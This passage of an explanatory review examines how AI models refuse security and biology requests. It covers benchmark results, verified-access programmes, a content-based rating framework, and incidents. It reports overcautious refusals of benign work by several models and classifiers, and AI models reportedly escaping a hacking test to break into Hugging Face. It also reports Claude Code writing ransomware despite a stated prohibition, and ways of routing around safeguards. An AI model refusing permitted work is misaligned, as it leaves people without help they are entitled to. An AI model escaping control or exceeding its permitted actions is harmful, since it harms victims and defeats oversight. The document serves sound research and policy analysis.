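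Both claims significantly raised refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, a Swiss model, and the grander claim usually raised them more. Qwen 3 hardly refused anything either way. In another test, on paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, the supreme-court claim raised Llama's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma refused almost nothing with or without it.

This is a much better test of a claim's effect than the competition data, because the requests were identical and the researchers used settings that minimise random variation. It is also slight evidence against the idea that models mistake such claims for jailbreaks, since Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite claim of legal authority than after wording taken from an actual jailbreak. But the subject is law, all four models are small, and only Gemma 4 dates from 2026. In their own, much narrower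 test of one model, Zhang and colleagues found that adding single words suggesting authorisation or defence to requests neither helped nor clearly hurt.

Evidence from larger models suggests the opposite. Jones and colleagues had eight models from 2025 and 2026 work as agents on security tests of government, hospital, power grid and transport websites. In the realistic version of the test, six models refused at most 5% of the tasks. When asked why they had gone ahead, the models most often cited the scope and permission stated in their instructions.

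Such explanations are weak evidence. In one set of tasks, 69% of them mentioned a defensive purpose that appeared nowhere in the instructions, and the researchers didn't compare the same tasks with and without the stated permission. Still, permission seems unlikely to have made these models refuse more often. A formal brief to an agent may affect models differently from a student's remark in a chat, or newer models may be more trusting, perhaps too trusting.

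Anthropic also entered a team made up entirely of Claude agents in the April 2026 competition, and it finished seventh out of eleven. Refusals evidently didn't stop it from defending a network, although the press report gives no refusal figures. Companies have complained that current commercial models blocked them during real attacks. A new version of the competition study would need to count blocks by safety classifiers separately from the model's own refusals.

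## Biology as a comparison: where information itself is restricted

In computer security, AI developers allow a lot of general explanation and mainly block help with malware, exploits and finding difficult flaws. In biology, they also restrict explanations. An assistant may refuse to give a biologist step-by-step help with a risky experiment, even though the answer would contain no code and nothing that works by itself.

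### Why developers hold back biological explanations

Information itself is restricted in biology partly because the worst outcome could be so bad. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Some malware also spreads by itself, but it damages computers and kills people only indirectly, for example when a hospital loses its systems.

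Biological harm is also harder to repair. When someone reports a flaw in a program, the maker can often release a fix within weeks, and users can switch the program off in the meantime. Neither is possible for the human body, and a vaccine or treatment may take years. The security profession's case for publishing flaws relies on someone being able to fix them, so it is much weaker in biology. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for the risks the company prepares for in advance, including that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". But OpenAI also tracks cybersecurity under that framework, and its Model Spec puts biological and cyber weapons behind the same red line, so the difference between the two fields is one of degree.

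Unlike a finished keylogger, a laboratory protocol needs someone skilled to carry it out, and much of that skill is hard to put into words. So by Young and Moody's reasoning about ready-to-run code, biological explanations should be among the safer things an assistant can give.

Anthropic argues that materials and equipment have become easier to get, so lack of know-how is now a larger part of what stops people from making biological weapons. An assistant can also help when an experiment goes wrong, which a website can't. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) accordingly treats both laboratory troubleshooting and step-by-step instructions as risky.

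The evidence that assistants can supply this know-how is mixed. Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, and those with an unrestricted Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans than those with only the internet. In 2025, the research group Active Site tested laboratory work rather than planning. It had 153 novices spend eight weeks on tasks modelled on work with viruses, and those with AI models did not succeed significantly more often overall than those with only the internet.

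Bad advice may explain part of that result, which looked like support for the know-how barrier. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and notebooks. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 29 went on to use the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices.

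### How RefusalBench matches its requests

In May 2026, a team at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence tested how 19 leading models respond to biological risk. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, used 141 requests about protein design, arranged in 47 bundles of three. The requests in a bundle set the same kind of task, such as designing a protein that binds to a given target, but the target changes:

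- In the benign version, it is a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- In the borderline version, it comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens.
- In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls.

Each model received every request five times, with the same short system prompt, and model judges classified the answers.

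The results for Claude show why harmless and dangerous requests should be compared on the same task. When the target was an ordinary human protein, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A test that compared harmless structure predictions with dangerous enzyme designs would find a gap of more than 70 percentage points even if the target's risk had no effect on refusals. Young and Moody's comparison of thirteen coding models has this weakness.

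Suppose a model's refusal rate is roughly *t* + *b*, where *t* depends on the task and *b* on the risk of the target. Within a bundle the task stays the same, so it drops out when a researcher subtracts the benign rate from the dual-use rate:

(*t* + *b*₃) − (*t* + *b*₁) = *b*₃ − *b*₁

The Claude models refused every request to make a protein more stable, including the benign ones, so the subtraction can't measure any response to risk in those bundles.

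The benign and dual-use versions are also less closely matched than they sound. In Weidener and colleagues' sample bundle, they name different design software and ask for different binding strengths, and the dual-use version states that the target is a regulated agent. A model could have reacted to that label without recognising the danger on its own.

### From 0.1% to 94.6% on the same requests

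Strict refusal here means declining outright or steering the user to a different task. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did this for 0.1% of requests and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 for 94.6%. Across the 18 models in the main run, refusals rose with risk, from 20.0% of benign requests to 33.6% of borderline and 41.8% of dual-use ones. Few individual models followed that gentle slope:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All requests | Control set |
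|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
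| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The last column comes from a separate control set of 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. Each has an openly harmful aim, asks for a procedure and gives no defensive or medical purpose. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only one of 75 attempts, so their helpfulness on benign requests doesn't show good judgement. Only eight of the 19 models reached the 95% refusal rate that Weidener and colleagues set as the standard.

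The control set also helps interpret Kimi K2.6's overall refusal rate, which makes it look like the safest model. Kimi K2.6 refused all the control requests, but also nearly all the benign ones. Grok 4.20 refused all the control requests too, but only 3% of the benign ones.

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate, which puts Grok first with 0.787 and Kimi near the bottom with 0.038. This assumes that a model should refuse dual-use requests, which is debatable because those requests keep a legitimate research context. Someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin may well be working on an antidote. Applied Scientific Intelligence's live *RefusalBench* table replaces the dual-use rate with the refusal rate on the control set, which raises Gemini's score from 0.13 to 0.92.

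Gemini had a low refusal rate on dual-use requests, but in 64.3% of its answers to them it helped with part of the task, left out something substantial and added a caveat. Nine of the 18 models in this part of the analysis gave answers like this fairly often. Such an answer could be a good safe-completion or a nearly complete protocol with a warning, and Weidener and colleagues didn't measure how much usable detail these answers contained.

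### What did and didn't predict refusal

The developer's home region did not predict refusal. American and Asian models did not differ significantly in how often they refused benign requests (p = 0.393), and Kimi and DeepSeek, both Chinese, were near opposite ends of the range of refusal rates. However, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it included only one European model.

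After adjusting for task and risk, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high on Anthropic's service as elsewhere, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 78. Weidener and colleagues describe this as an effect of the provider, but it is a finding about Anthropic in particular. OpenAI's two models refused 65.8% and 20.7% of requests, so knowing that a model came from OpenAI would have been little help in predicting whether it would refuse.

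The effect may come from a filter outside the Claude models. All the models' refusals on the control set were returned as content-filter blocks, and 99.8% of their refusals in the main test had the same general reason, safety policy. A filter could easily produce that pattern. RefusalBench tests what a customer gets, including the filter.

Claude's refusals of benign requests also varied by task. Before testing, the team ranked the eight types of task by how directly someone could act on the result, and the refusals broadly followed this ranking. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.976, but its percentages give 0.88, which is still strong for eight tasks.

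A short experiment with other system prompts gave a result similar to the student competition, where claims of authorisation were associated with more refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 37 of 60 attempts at benign requests when it was told that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher, up from 25. The 60 attempts were 12 requests sent five times each, so the increase could be partly chance. Amazon's Nova Pro refused almost nothing until it was instructed to decline when in doubt, and then it refused 86.7%.

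### Why a rule about code gives no guidance here

Of the 141 requests, 126 belong to tasks other than scripting, and most of those are for designs, methods or explanations. Under Young and Moody's definitions, nearly all of the 126 would count as knowledge requests, whether the target was a harmless human protein or a dangerous toxin. A rule of refusing code and allowing knowledge would block the 15 scripting requests, including the benign ones, and allow almost all the others.

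Developers therefore decide what to refuse by the level of detail. OpenAI trains its models to give the public high-level insights into dual-use biology while withholding enough detail to stop a novice from misusing them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a similar distinction. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 requests. If the general public sends them, a model should refuse 398 and answer 144, including requests for high-level or commonly known information about risky subjects. For example, a model should explain in general terms why a virus is dangerous, but it shouldn't give detailed guidance on obtaining it.

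RefusalBench can't show whether models follow this rule, because it varies the target but not the level of detail. BioTIER covers both general and detailed questions but doesn't pair them on the same subject. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that, among 52 models, the overcautious ones mostly erred on harmless questions close to the dangerous ones. On those questions, a model has to judge the level of detail, because the subject alone would suggest refusing.

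In practice, classifiers still restrict whole subjects. Anthropic started Fable 5 with what it called a "very broad biology classifier" and later narrowed it. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that after that change, dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about how a substance used to prepare patient samples acts on human cells. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it.

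These boundaries also change quickly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the permitted questions on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. The percentages in RefusalBench therefore describe how models behaved in May 2026. The change in Opus 5.5 also suggests that many of its earlier refusals added very little safety.

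A more basic objection to this caution is that a block on Claude adds little protection if a nearly equal model will explain the same thing. SecureBio found that even the most careful open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests, and it estimates that such models are only about four months behind closed ones. The best reply is probably that some harms are bad enough to justify a block that reduces the risk only slightly, which is much harder to argue for a basic keylogger.

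### What carries over to code

The matched design would also work well for code. A tester could ask for the same program several times, changing only what it acts on, and repeat each version as a request for an explanation. Sorting the versions by risk would be harder than in biology. RefusalBench could use official lists of dangerous organisms, but no list can be used to determine whether scanning a particular server is harmful, because that depends on permission. The tester would have to state in the request whether there is permission, and that statement might itself change the refusal rate.

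A control set and the warning about overall refusal rates would be just as useful for code. The biology refusal rates themselves don't carry over, because a model that separates harmless from dangerous proteins may do badly with malware, especially if a different classifier handles each subject.

One result seems to bear directly on code, but it is weak evidence. The Claude models refused only 35% of borderline scripting requests, compared with 100% of borderline requests for every other task. Weidener and colleagues first call this a deliberate distinction between writing code about pathogen data and designing pathogen proteins, but later concede that it could be an oversight. The result rests on five requests, and the scripts did different work from the design tasks, so the comparison isn't matched. For dual-use targets, the Claude models refused every request, including scripting. GPT-5.5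 did the reverse, refusing 97% of scripting requests across all risk levels and 57% of structure predictions.

The tight limits developers place on explaining biology don't suit most security questions, since a software maker can usually fix a flaw and most malware can't cause a pandemic. But a lack of practical skill is less of a barrier in software. Someone with a complete malware design in plain English can ask another assistant to write the program, whereas using a detailed laboratory protocol still takes a laboratory and the skill to work in it. There is a good case for judging a design that complete as strictly as developers judge detail in biology.

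## Defenders blocked during attacks, and access for verified professionals

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company tried to use leading current AI models to work out what the intruders had done, but safeguards blocked much of that work. The student competition had already suggested that refusals could delay people defending a network, but it was an exercise with models from 2024.

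### The blocked analysis at Hugging Face

The intruders got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. The response team wanted AI models to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

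The team first tried commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests because they contained the intruders' actual commands, their exploit code and traces of the servers that controlled the attack. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face, AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days, and running the model in-house kept the attack data and the credentials inside the company.

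The disclosure didn't name the commercial models, but a fuller report later that month did. Fortune (2026) quotes the report's finding that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". Another summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, adds that the guardrails treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

"Guardrails" could mean either the models' own training or separate classifiers. For Fable, a classifier seems more likely, because it checks everything the model reads and this log was full of attack code. Either could explain Opus's refusals. Fable's blocked requests normally go to an Opus model, but that would have helped the team little because Opus was also refusing its requests.

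The team was asking for explanations of existing code rather than a new attack, so these were knowledge requests. Anthropic's rules from earlier that month also classed malware reverse engineering as benign. Most of the work should therefore have been allowed. The attack code in the input seems to have mattered more than what the team wanted to know about it.

The refusals didn't let the intruders in. According to noze, Hugging Face's monitoring gave the alerts too low a priority, so nobody connected them during the attack. But a slow analysis can do damage, because a company needs to know which credentials an intruder has taken to decide which to cancel first.

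Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives much the same advice. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models, one of them unreleased, that had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety classifiers for the test. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, pointed out that the attacker had no restrictions while the defender's forensic work was blocked.

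That asymmetry was real, but the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model with its classifiers off, which an ordinary criminal can't rent. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* criticises blanket refusals but concedes that the incident showed how capable such a model is as an attacker without classifiers. The case therefore supports keeping safeguards on the strongest models at least as much as it supports loosening them for defenders.

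OpenCode, which makes a popular AI coding agent, came under attack three months later. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached an old system on the night of 16 October. The company warned 1.4% of users of its hosted service, Console, that the intruder might have obtained their API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid AI account. Attackers were still trying to get into OpenCode's systems two days later.

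*OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports the company's announcement and its email to customers about the exposed keys. Neither mentions an AI model refusing to help with the investigation, so the Hugging Face case is much better evidence of refusals during an attack. The OpenCode breach is more relevant to verified access, because a stolen key lets a thief act as the account's owner.

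### Cisco Talos and the "safety penalty"

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), a researcher at Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the title phrase for the friction defenders face when guardrails meant to protect the public get in the way of legitimate security work. His examples are models that refuse to unscramble a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, which leaves analysts to do the work by hand.

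Bianco argues that most security teams can't afford to build a leading model, so they rent one and accept the provider's restrictions. Those restrictions have tightened as models have become better at cyberattacks. Attackers can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or one with its safety training removed. He thinks rented models used to be enough better than open-weight ones to justify the inconvenience, but have since lost most of that advantage.

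His remedy is "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organisation should have the final say over what its AI may do. Antipov's (2026) summary for the Russian site SecurityLab, *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, lists several ways to achieve this. A company can run a model on its own hardware or on rented machines, or automatically send refused requests to a fallback model. Companies in the same industry could also pay for a shared model.

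Bianco's evidence is mainly the Hugging Face incident and the student competition study. He doesn't report how often current models refuse defenders, and he says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but not by how long. His first practical recommendation is that security teams measure how often models refuse their requests, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

Even a low block rate could be a serious problem for automated work. Suppose an analysis has 40 steps, and each has a 2% chance of a block that stops the whole run. If the blocks are independent, about 45% of runs will finish. A person typing the same 40 requests would hit less than one block on average and could work around it.

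Two of Bianco's claims are also in tension. If open-weight models are nearly as good as the leading ones, defenders lose little by switching to them, but if they are much worse, keeping attackers away from the leading models has some benefit. Hugging Face's experience suggests that defenders lose little by switching when the task is reading logs, since GLM-5.2 did the job. But as Bianco points out, most companies lack Hugging Face's skill in running such models at short notice.

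### Testimony about unpredictable refusals

Other complaints come from individual professionals, none of whom counted refusals systematically. People in the industry said the same request got a detailed answer, a shortened answer or a flat refusal on different days, even after the developer had verified them. Antipov (2026) reports this second-hand in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, which draws at least partly on a TechCrunch article published three days earlier.

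The claim is plausible because models vary their answers to identical requests, and developers adjust classifiers after release. Claude Opus 5.5 became noticeably more willing to answer permitted biology questions within a week. The same request can also get a different result because the surrounding conversation or files have changed, which a frustrated user might not notice. Nobody can tell which of these causes applied without seeing the full conversations.

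In the same article by Antipov, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explains that testers need exploits because it is hard to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to use it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. An unnamed employee at a maker of smartphone components found that a model stopped work as soon as it detected a security task. But some researchers didn't consider the filters much of an obstacle, because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and looked for the vulnerabilities themselves.

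Two first-hand accounts describe blocks on fairly ordinary work. In the first, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), a professional attack tester, describes asking Claude Code in April 2026 about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes. The API returned an error message stating that the request had triggered cybersecurity restrictions, with a link to an application for verified access. The block evidently came from the service rather than from a refusal written by the model.

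./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angrier account by an engineer who asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product he was building. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He then used GLM 5.3, hosted on servers in the EU, to confirm that the flaw was real, fix it and check the result.

The engineer's account doesn't make clear which step triggered the block. Anthropic says ordinary users don't need verification to review code or patch known issues, so blocking the repair would have been a mistake under its own rules. But it lists validating exploits among the work that may require verification, so the block may have been intended if it came when he tried to prove that someone could exploit the flaw.

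Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to complaints about blocked defensive work by offering verified access, though they still block clearly malicious operations. In July 2026, Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and expected that approved users would still have legitimate work blocked.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

After the Hugging Face incident, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, complained in SecureWorld that no leading AI provider offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. Her claim was too broad, because Anthropic and OpenAI both had programmes for verified professionals by then, but she had a point about the newest Claude models. According to Anthropic's August announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, its programme had until then covered only Opus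 and Sonnet, so verification could have helped Hugging Face with Opus but not with Fable.

In October, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level with three:

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
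| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Hugging Face's analysis would fall in the lowest tier. The middle tier covers much of what Anthropic classed as high-risk dual use in its rules for Fable 5. Approved users get these permissions on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not on Fable.

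Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Defense Access requires only the usual identity check and description of the work, plus some basic account security. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can point to an accreditation or to public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with recognised certificates and has done recent work for a client. Staff at this level also need background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

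Every tier prohibits operations such as mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage and election interference. The programme does not change safeguards in other areas, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with virology.

An approved organisation can use Claude only for work on its own systems unless it gets separate permission to serve clients. This matters because many companies bring in outside specialists after a break-in. A specialist firm can apply to use Claude in a managed service, where the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only the finished report or repaired code. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. It doesn't yet approve products that let clients question the model directly.

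The programme's limits may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Helton joined in April, a few days after registering, and Anthropic told him in the approval email that ransomware was still off limits. He reports that Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, wrote ransomware for him anyway. This was a single test, and Anthropic has since redesigned the programme, but it suggests that lifting the blocks on dual-use work also weakened the block on ransomware.

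### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. When OpenAI announced it, verified users still couldn't create malware, steal data or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests. By June 2026, the company was also offering a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for work such as exploit development that goes beyond analysis. It now calls the programme Daybreak and has two levels above ordinary access:

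| Level | Who can apply | Intended work | Where the model refuses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching | Nowhere |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting vulnerability reports, checking patches | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | The same models, plus Astra and other newer ones, and specialised cyber models |

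The Astra system card reports that Astra completed nearly all of the exploit tasks with Daybreak Blue. But as the last column shows, Astra still applies its standard safeguards to Blue users as of November 2026, and only Red users get fewer refusals. OpenAI is working on extending the reduced refusals to Blue. Until it does, defenders with Blue access have to choose between Astra with its standard safeguards and a weaker model that refuses less.

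Approval doesn't take effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app, the user also has to turn on a switch that is off by default. These steps keep the extra permissions away from work that doesn't need them, but a newly approved team under attack could easily overlook a setting and conclude that its approval had failed.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI limits the programme to internal use by default and directs companies that want to serve outside clients to a separate scheme. In its overview of Daybreak, OpenAI gives no target time for reviewing applications.

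### Checking people instead of wording

Fras observes in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained* that a request to find an application's vulnerabilities doesn't prove that the person owns the application, and neither does adding "I have permission." With verified access, the AI developer checks a passport, company registration or professional record once, outside the conversation, and the assistant then answers the same request differently depending on the account.

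Helton compares this with the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank confirms each customer's identity, learns what activity is normal for that customer, and watches high-risk customers more closely. US banks are legally required to do this, and Helton wonders whether AI developers are preparing for lawsuits over attacks that their models assisted. He doesn't know whether the motive is legal protection or safety, but either would lead to similar programmes.

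Identity is easier to check than authorisation. A passport can show that an applicant is a real penetration tester, but not that a particular hospital has hired her to test its network. OpenAI's policy for Daybreak users counts dual-use work as abuse if the user lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond it. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. In both cases the developer mostly relies on the customer's word about the target, but it now knows whom to hold responsible if that word is false.

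The wording of a request still matters, because a verified user who announces a malicious purpose should get a refusal in any of Anthropic's tiers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that asking for identification and a professional purpose won't prevent all misuse, and that these checks work alongside its other safeguards.

Verified accounts are also worth stealing, because an API key to an account with Red Team Access could give a thief the attack tools that the checks were meant to withhold. OpenCode's Console stored customers' API keys so colleagues could share an account, and anyone who copies such a key can use it until the owner cancels it. After the breach, some users reported bills for usage that wasn't theirs, in one case $1,700, although OpenCode hasn't confirmed that anyone copied or used a key.

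Without strict security requirements, a developer could verify one person and end up serving someone who stole that person's credentials. Anthropic's Defense Access currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it won't allow long-lived keys at all. The two higher tiers don't allow API keys. OpenAI's physical security key for individual applicants has a similar purpose, since a thief can't copy it remotely. These measures make verified access slower to set up, especially for small teams.

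### Delay, exclusion and privacy

Applying for access can take too long for a company that is already under attack. The Hugging Face intruders moved through its systems over a single weekend, and even Anthropic's fastest target is two days. Neither developer's description of its programme includes a quicker route for emergencies. The developers' best answer is that security teams should apply before an attack, just as they would sign a contract with an incident response firm in advance. That works for a bank, but a small manufacturer may not think of it until its files are locked, and would then do better to call a specialist firm that is already approved to serve clients.

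With an emergency route, the developer would check identities least carefully when impersonation was easiest. An attacker who has just broken into a company can describe the intrusion convincingly and may control an employee's email account.

Individuals can join the lower tier of both programmes but not normally the higher one. Those eligible for Anthropic's Defense Access include independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. They may confirm that a vulnerability is real, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access. If Anley is right that confirmation often requires an exploit, the boundary between confirming a vulnerability and developing an exploit will be hard to find in practice. The programmes presumably favour organisations because they have more to lose and can supervise their staff, though a freelance tester with a long public record may be easier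 to trust than an employee with none.

Some organisations may also be denied access because of where they operate or whom they serve. In October, Anthropic said it weighs an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities and the risk that an authority could compel access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The criteria name no countries, so an applicant can't tell in advance how much its location will count. They make sense for software that a government might seize for its own attacks, but they can leave an honest hospital or university without help because of its location. Anthropic is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

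For companies outside the United States, this dependence is an argument for Bianco's idea of operational sovereignty. When US export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June, a defender who relied on the model would have lost access even with an approved application.

Privacy is a harder problem because the programmes include monitoring. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse. That data may include customers' records, stolen passwords or details of an unfixed flaw. Antipov puts the value of an unknown vulnerability at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and reports that Crowdfense, which develops exploits, prefers local models for that work.

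Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption within Anthropic's programme, so ./techtipsy is not quite right to complain that applicants give up any exemption. Anthropic also plans a system that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. These options mainly help large customers. An individual engineer who objects to uploading a passport can either accept the ordinary safeguards or use another model.

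Exempting every verified user would remove much of the protection. The developer can't check authorisation for each target beforehand, so it relies on reviewing conversations for abuse afterwards, which it can't do if it hasn't kept them.

### Attackers who use other models

WWT argues that blanket refusals on hosted models stop few determined attackers but reliably obstruct defenders. Criminals can download an open-weight model instead of using one from Anthropic or OpenAI. According to Antipov, Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, says the restrictions push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese models such as GLM.

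How much a refusal hinders attackers depends on the task. Hugging Face found a downloadable model good enough for analysing logs, so blocking the same analysis on Claude could hardly have hindered an attacker. But in Anthropic's Firefox test of exploit development, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits almost twice as often as Opus 5. That gap between two strong models from the same company suggests that an attacker forced to use a weaker model can be much less effective, even if that model never refuses.

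The case for verified access is therefore much stronger for writing exploits than for analysing an attack that has already happened. An intruder who uploads a log of their own attack learns little from the analysis, while the victim may learn which accounts to shut down. Yet Anthropic lists malware analysis and incident response among the uses of Defense Access, and its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for everyone else. Allowing more of that work for everyone would have helped Hugging Face without requiring an application, a passport or a two-day wait.

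## A proposal to decide by technical content instead of topic or stated intent

Verified access only helps people whose identity a developer has checked. With everyone else, an assistant has little information beyond the request itself. In February 2026, researchers at Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities, proposed a framework for judging requests by their technical content. Under this framework, an assistant ignores the user's stated reason and weighs how much the answer would help an attack against how much it would help a defence.

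*Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular's summary of the proposal, criticises policies that ban broad topics, rely on stated intent or list capabilities considered offensive. A ban on malware as a topic would stop an analyst from studying an infection. Stated intent is unreliable because attackers can lie about it, and lists of offensive capabilities include many techniques that defenders also use.

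The main example is a pair of requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords and other secrets, extract them and delete the logs. The requests differed only in their stated purpose, but three frontier models refused one and complied with the other. In another comparison, three frontier models refused to help copy all the user posts from a website that blocks automated visitors, but agreed to collect the passwords and clear the logs, which is surely more dangerous.

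A larger study also found that models treat requests with identical technical content differently. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 50 ambiguous security questions from a public forum. The models fully complied 75.3% of the time when asked directly, but only 57.8% when the conversation appeared to show that the assistant had already refused.

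### Five ratings for each request

Irregular's researchers rate each request on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of a complete attack the model would carry out by complying | Almost none to "primary execution" |
| Offensive risk | How severe and how likely the harm would be if the user were an attacker | Low to high |
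| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer contains | Non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer would improve the user's security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often people with good reasons make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common |

The risk rating covers how widely and quickly the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely defenders are to notice. Technical complexity is a rough guide to uplift, since most people gain more from an answer that takes ten years' experience to write than from one a beginner could produce. Expected frequency mainly shows how many honest users a refusal would affect. The researchers treat rarity as a weak sign of malice, because administrators do some legitimate jobs only once a year.

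The extra dimensions can separate requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques put in the same category. For example, two requests are about making a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a brand of office network equipment. The researchers' experts rated the Windows request low-risk, apprentice-level and quite common, and the network equipment request medium-risk, expert-level and quite uncommon. Antivirus software would probably catch a malicious program that starts with Windows, but detection is weaker on network equipment.

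None of the five ratings depends directly on whether the user wants code or an explanation. A complete malware design in plain English could therefore score higher on offensive contribution than a short program that does one small part of an attack. But the researchers acknowledge that some requests would get the same ratings whether the model gave guidance, wrote code or carried out the action itself. They suggest that a later version could separate assistance from execution, which would matter most for agents.

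### From ratings to a decision

An organisation needs a policy, which is a rule for turning the ratings into a decision. The simplest of the researchers' three example policies uses only two ratings. Under it, the assistant helps if offensive risk is low and defensive benefit is at least moderate, and refuses otherwise.

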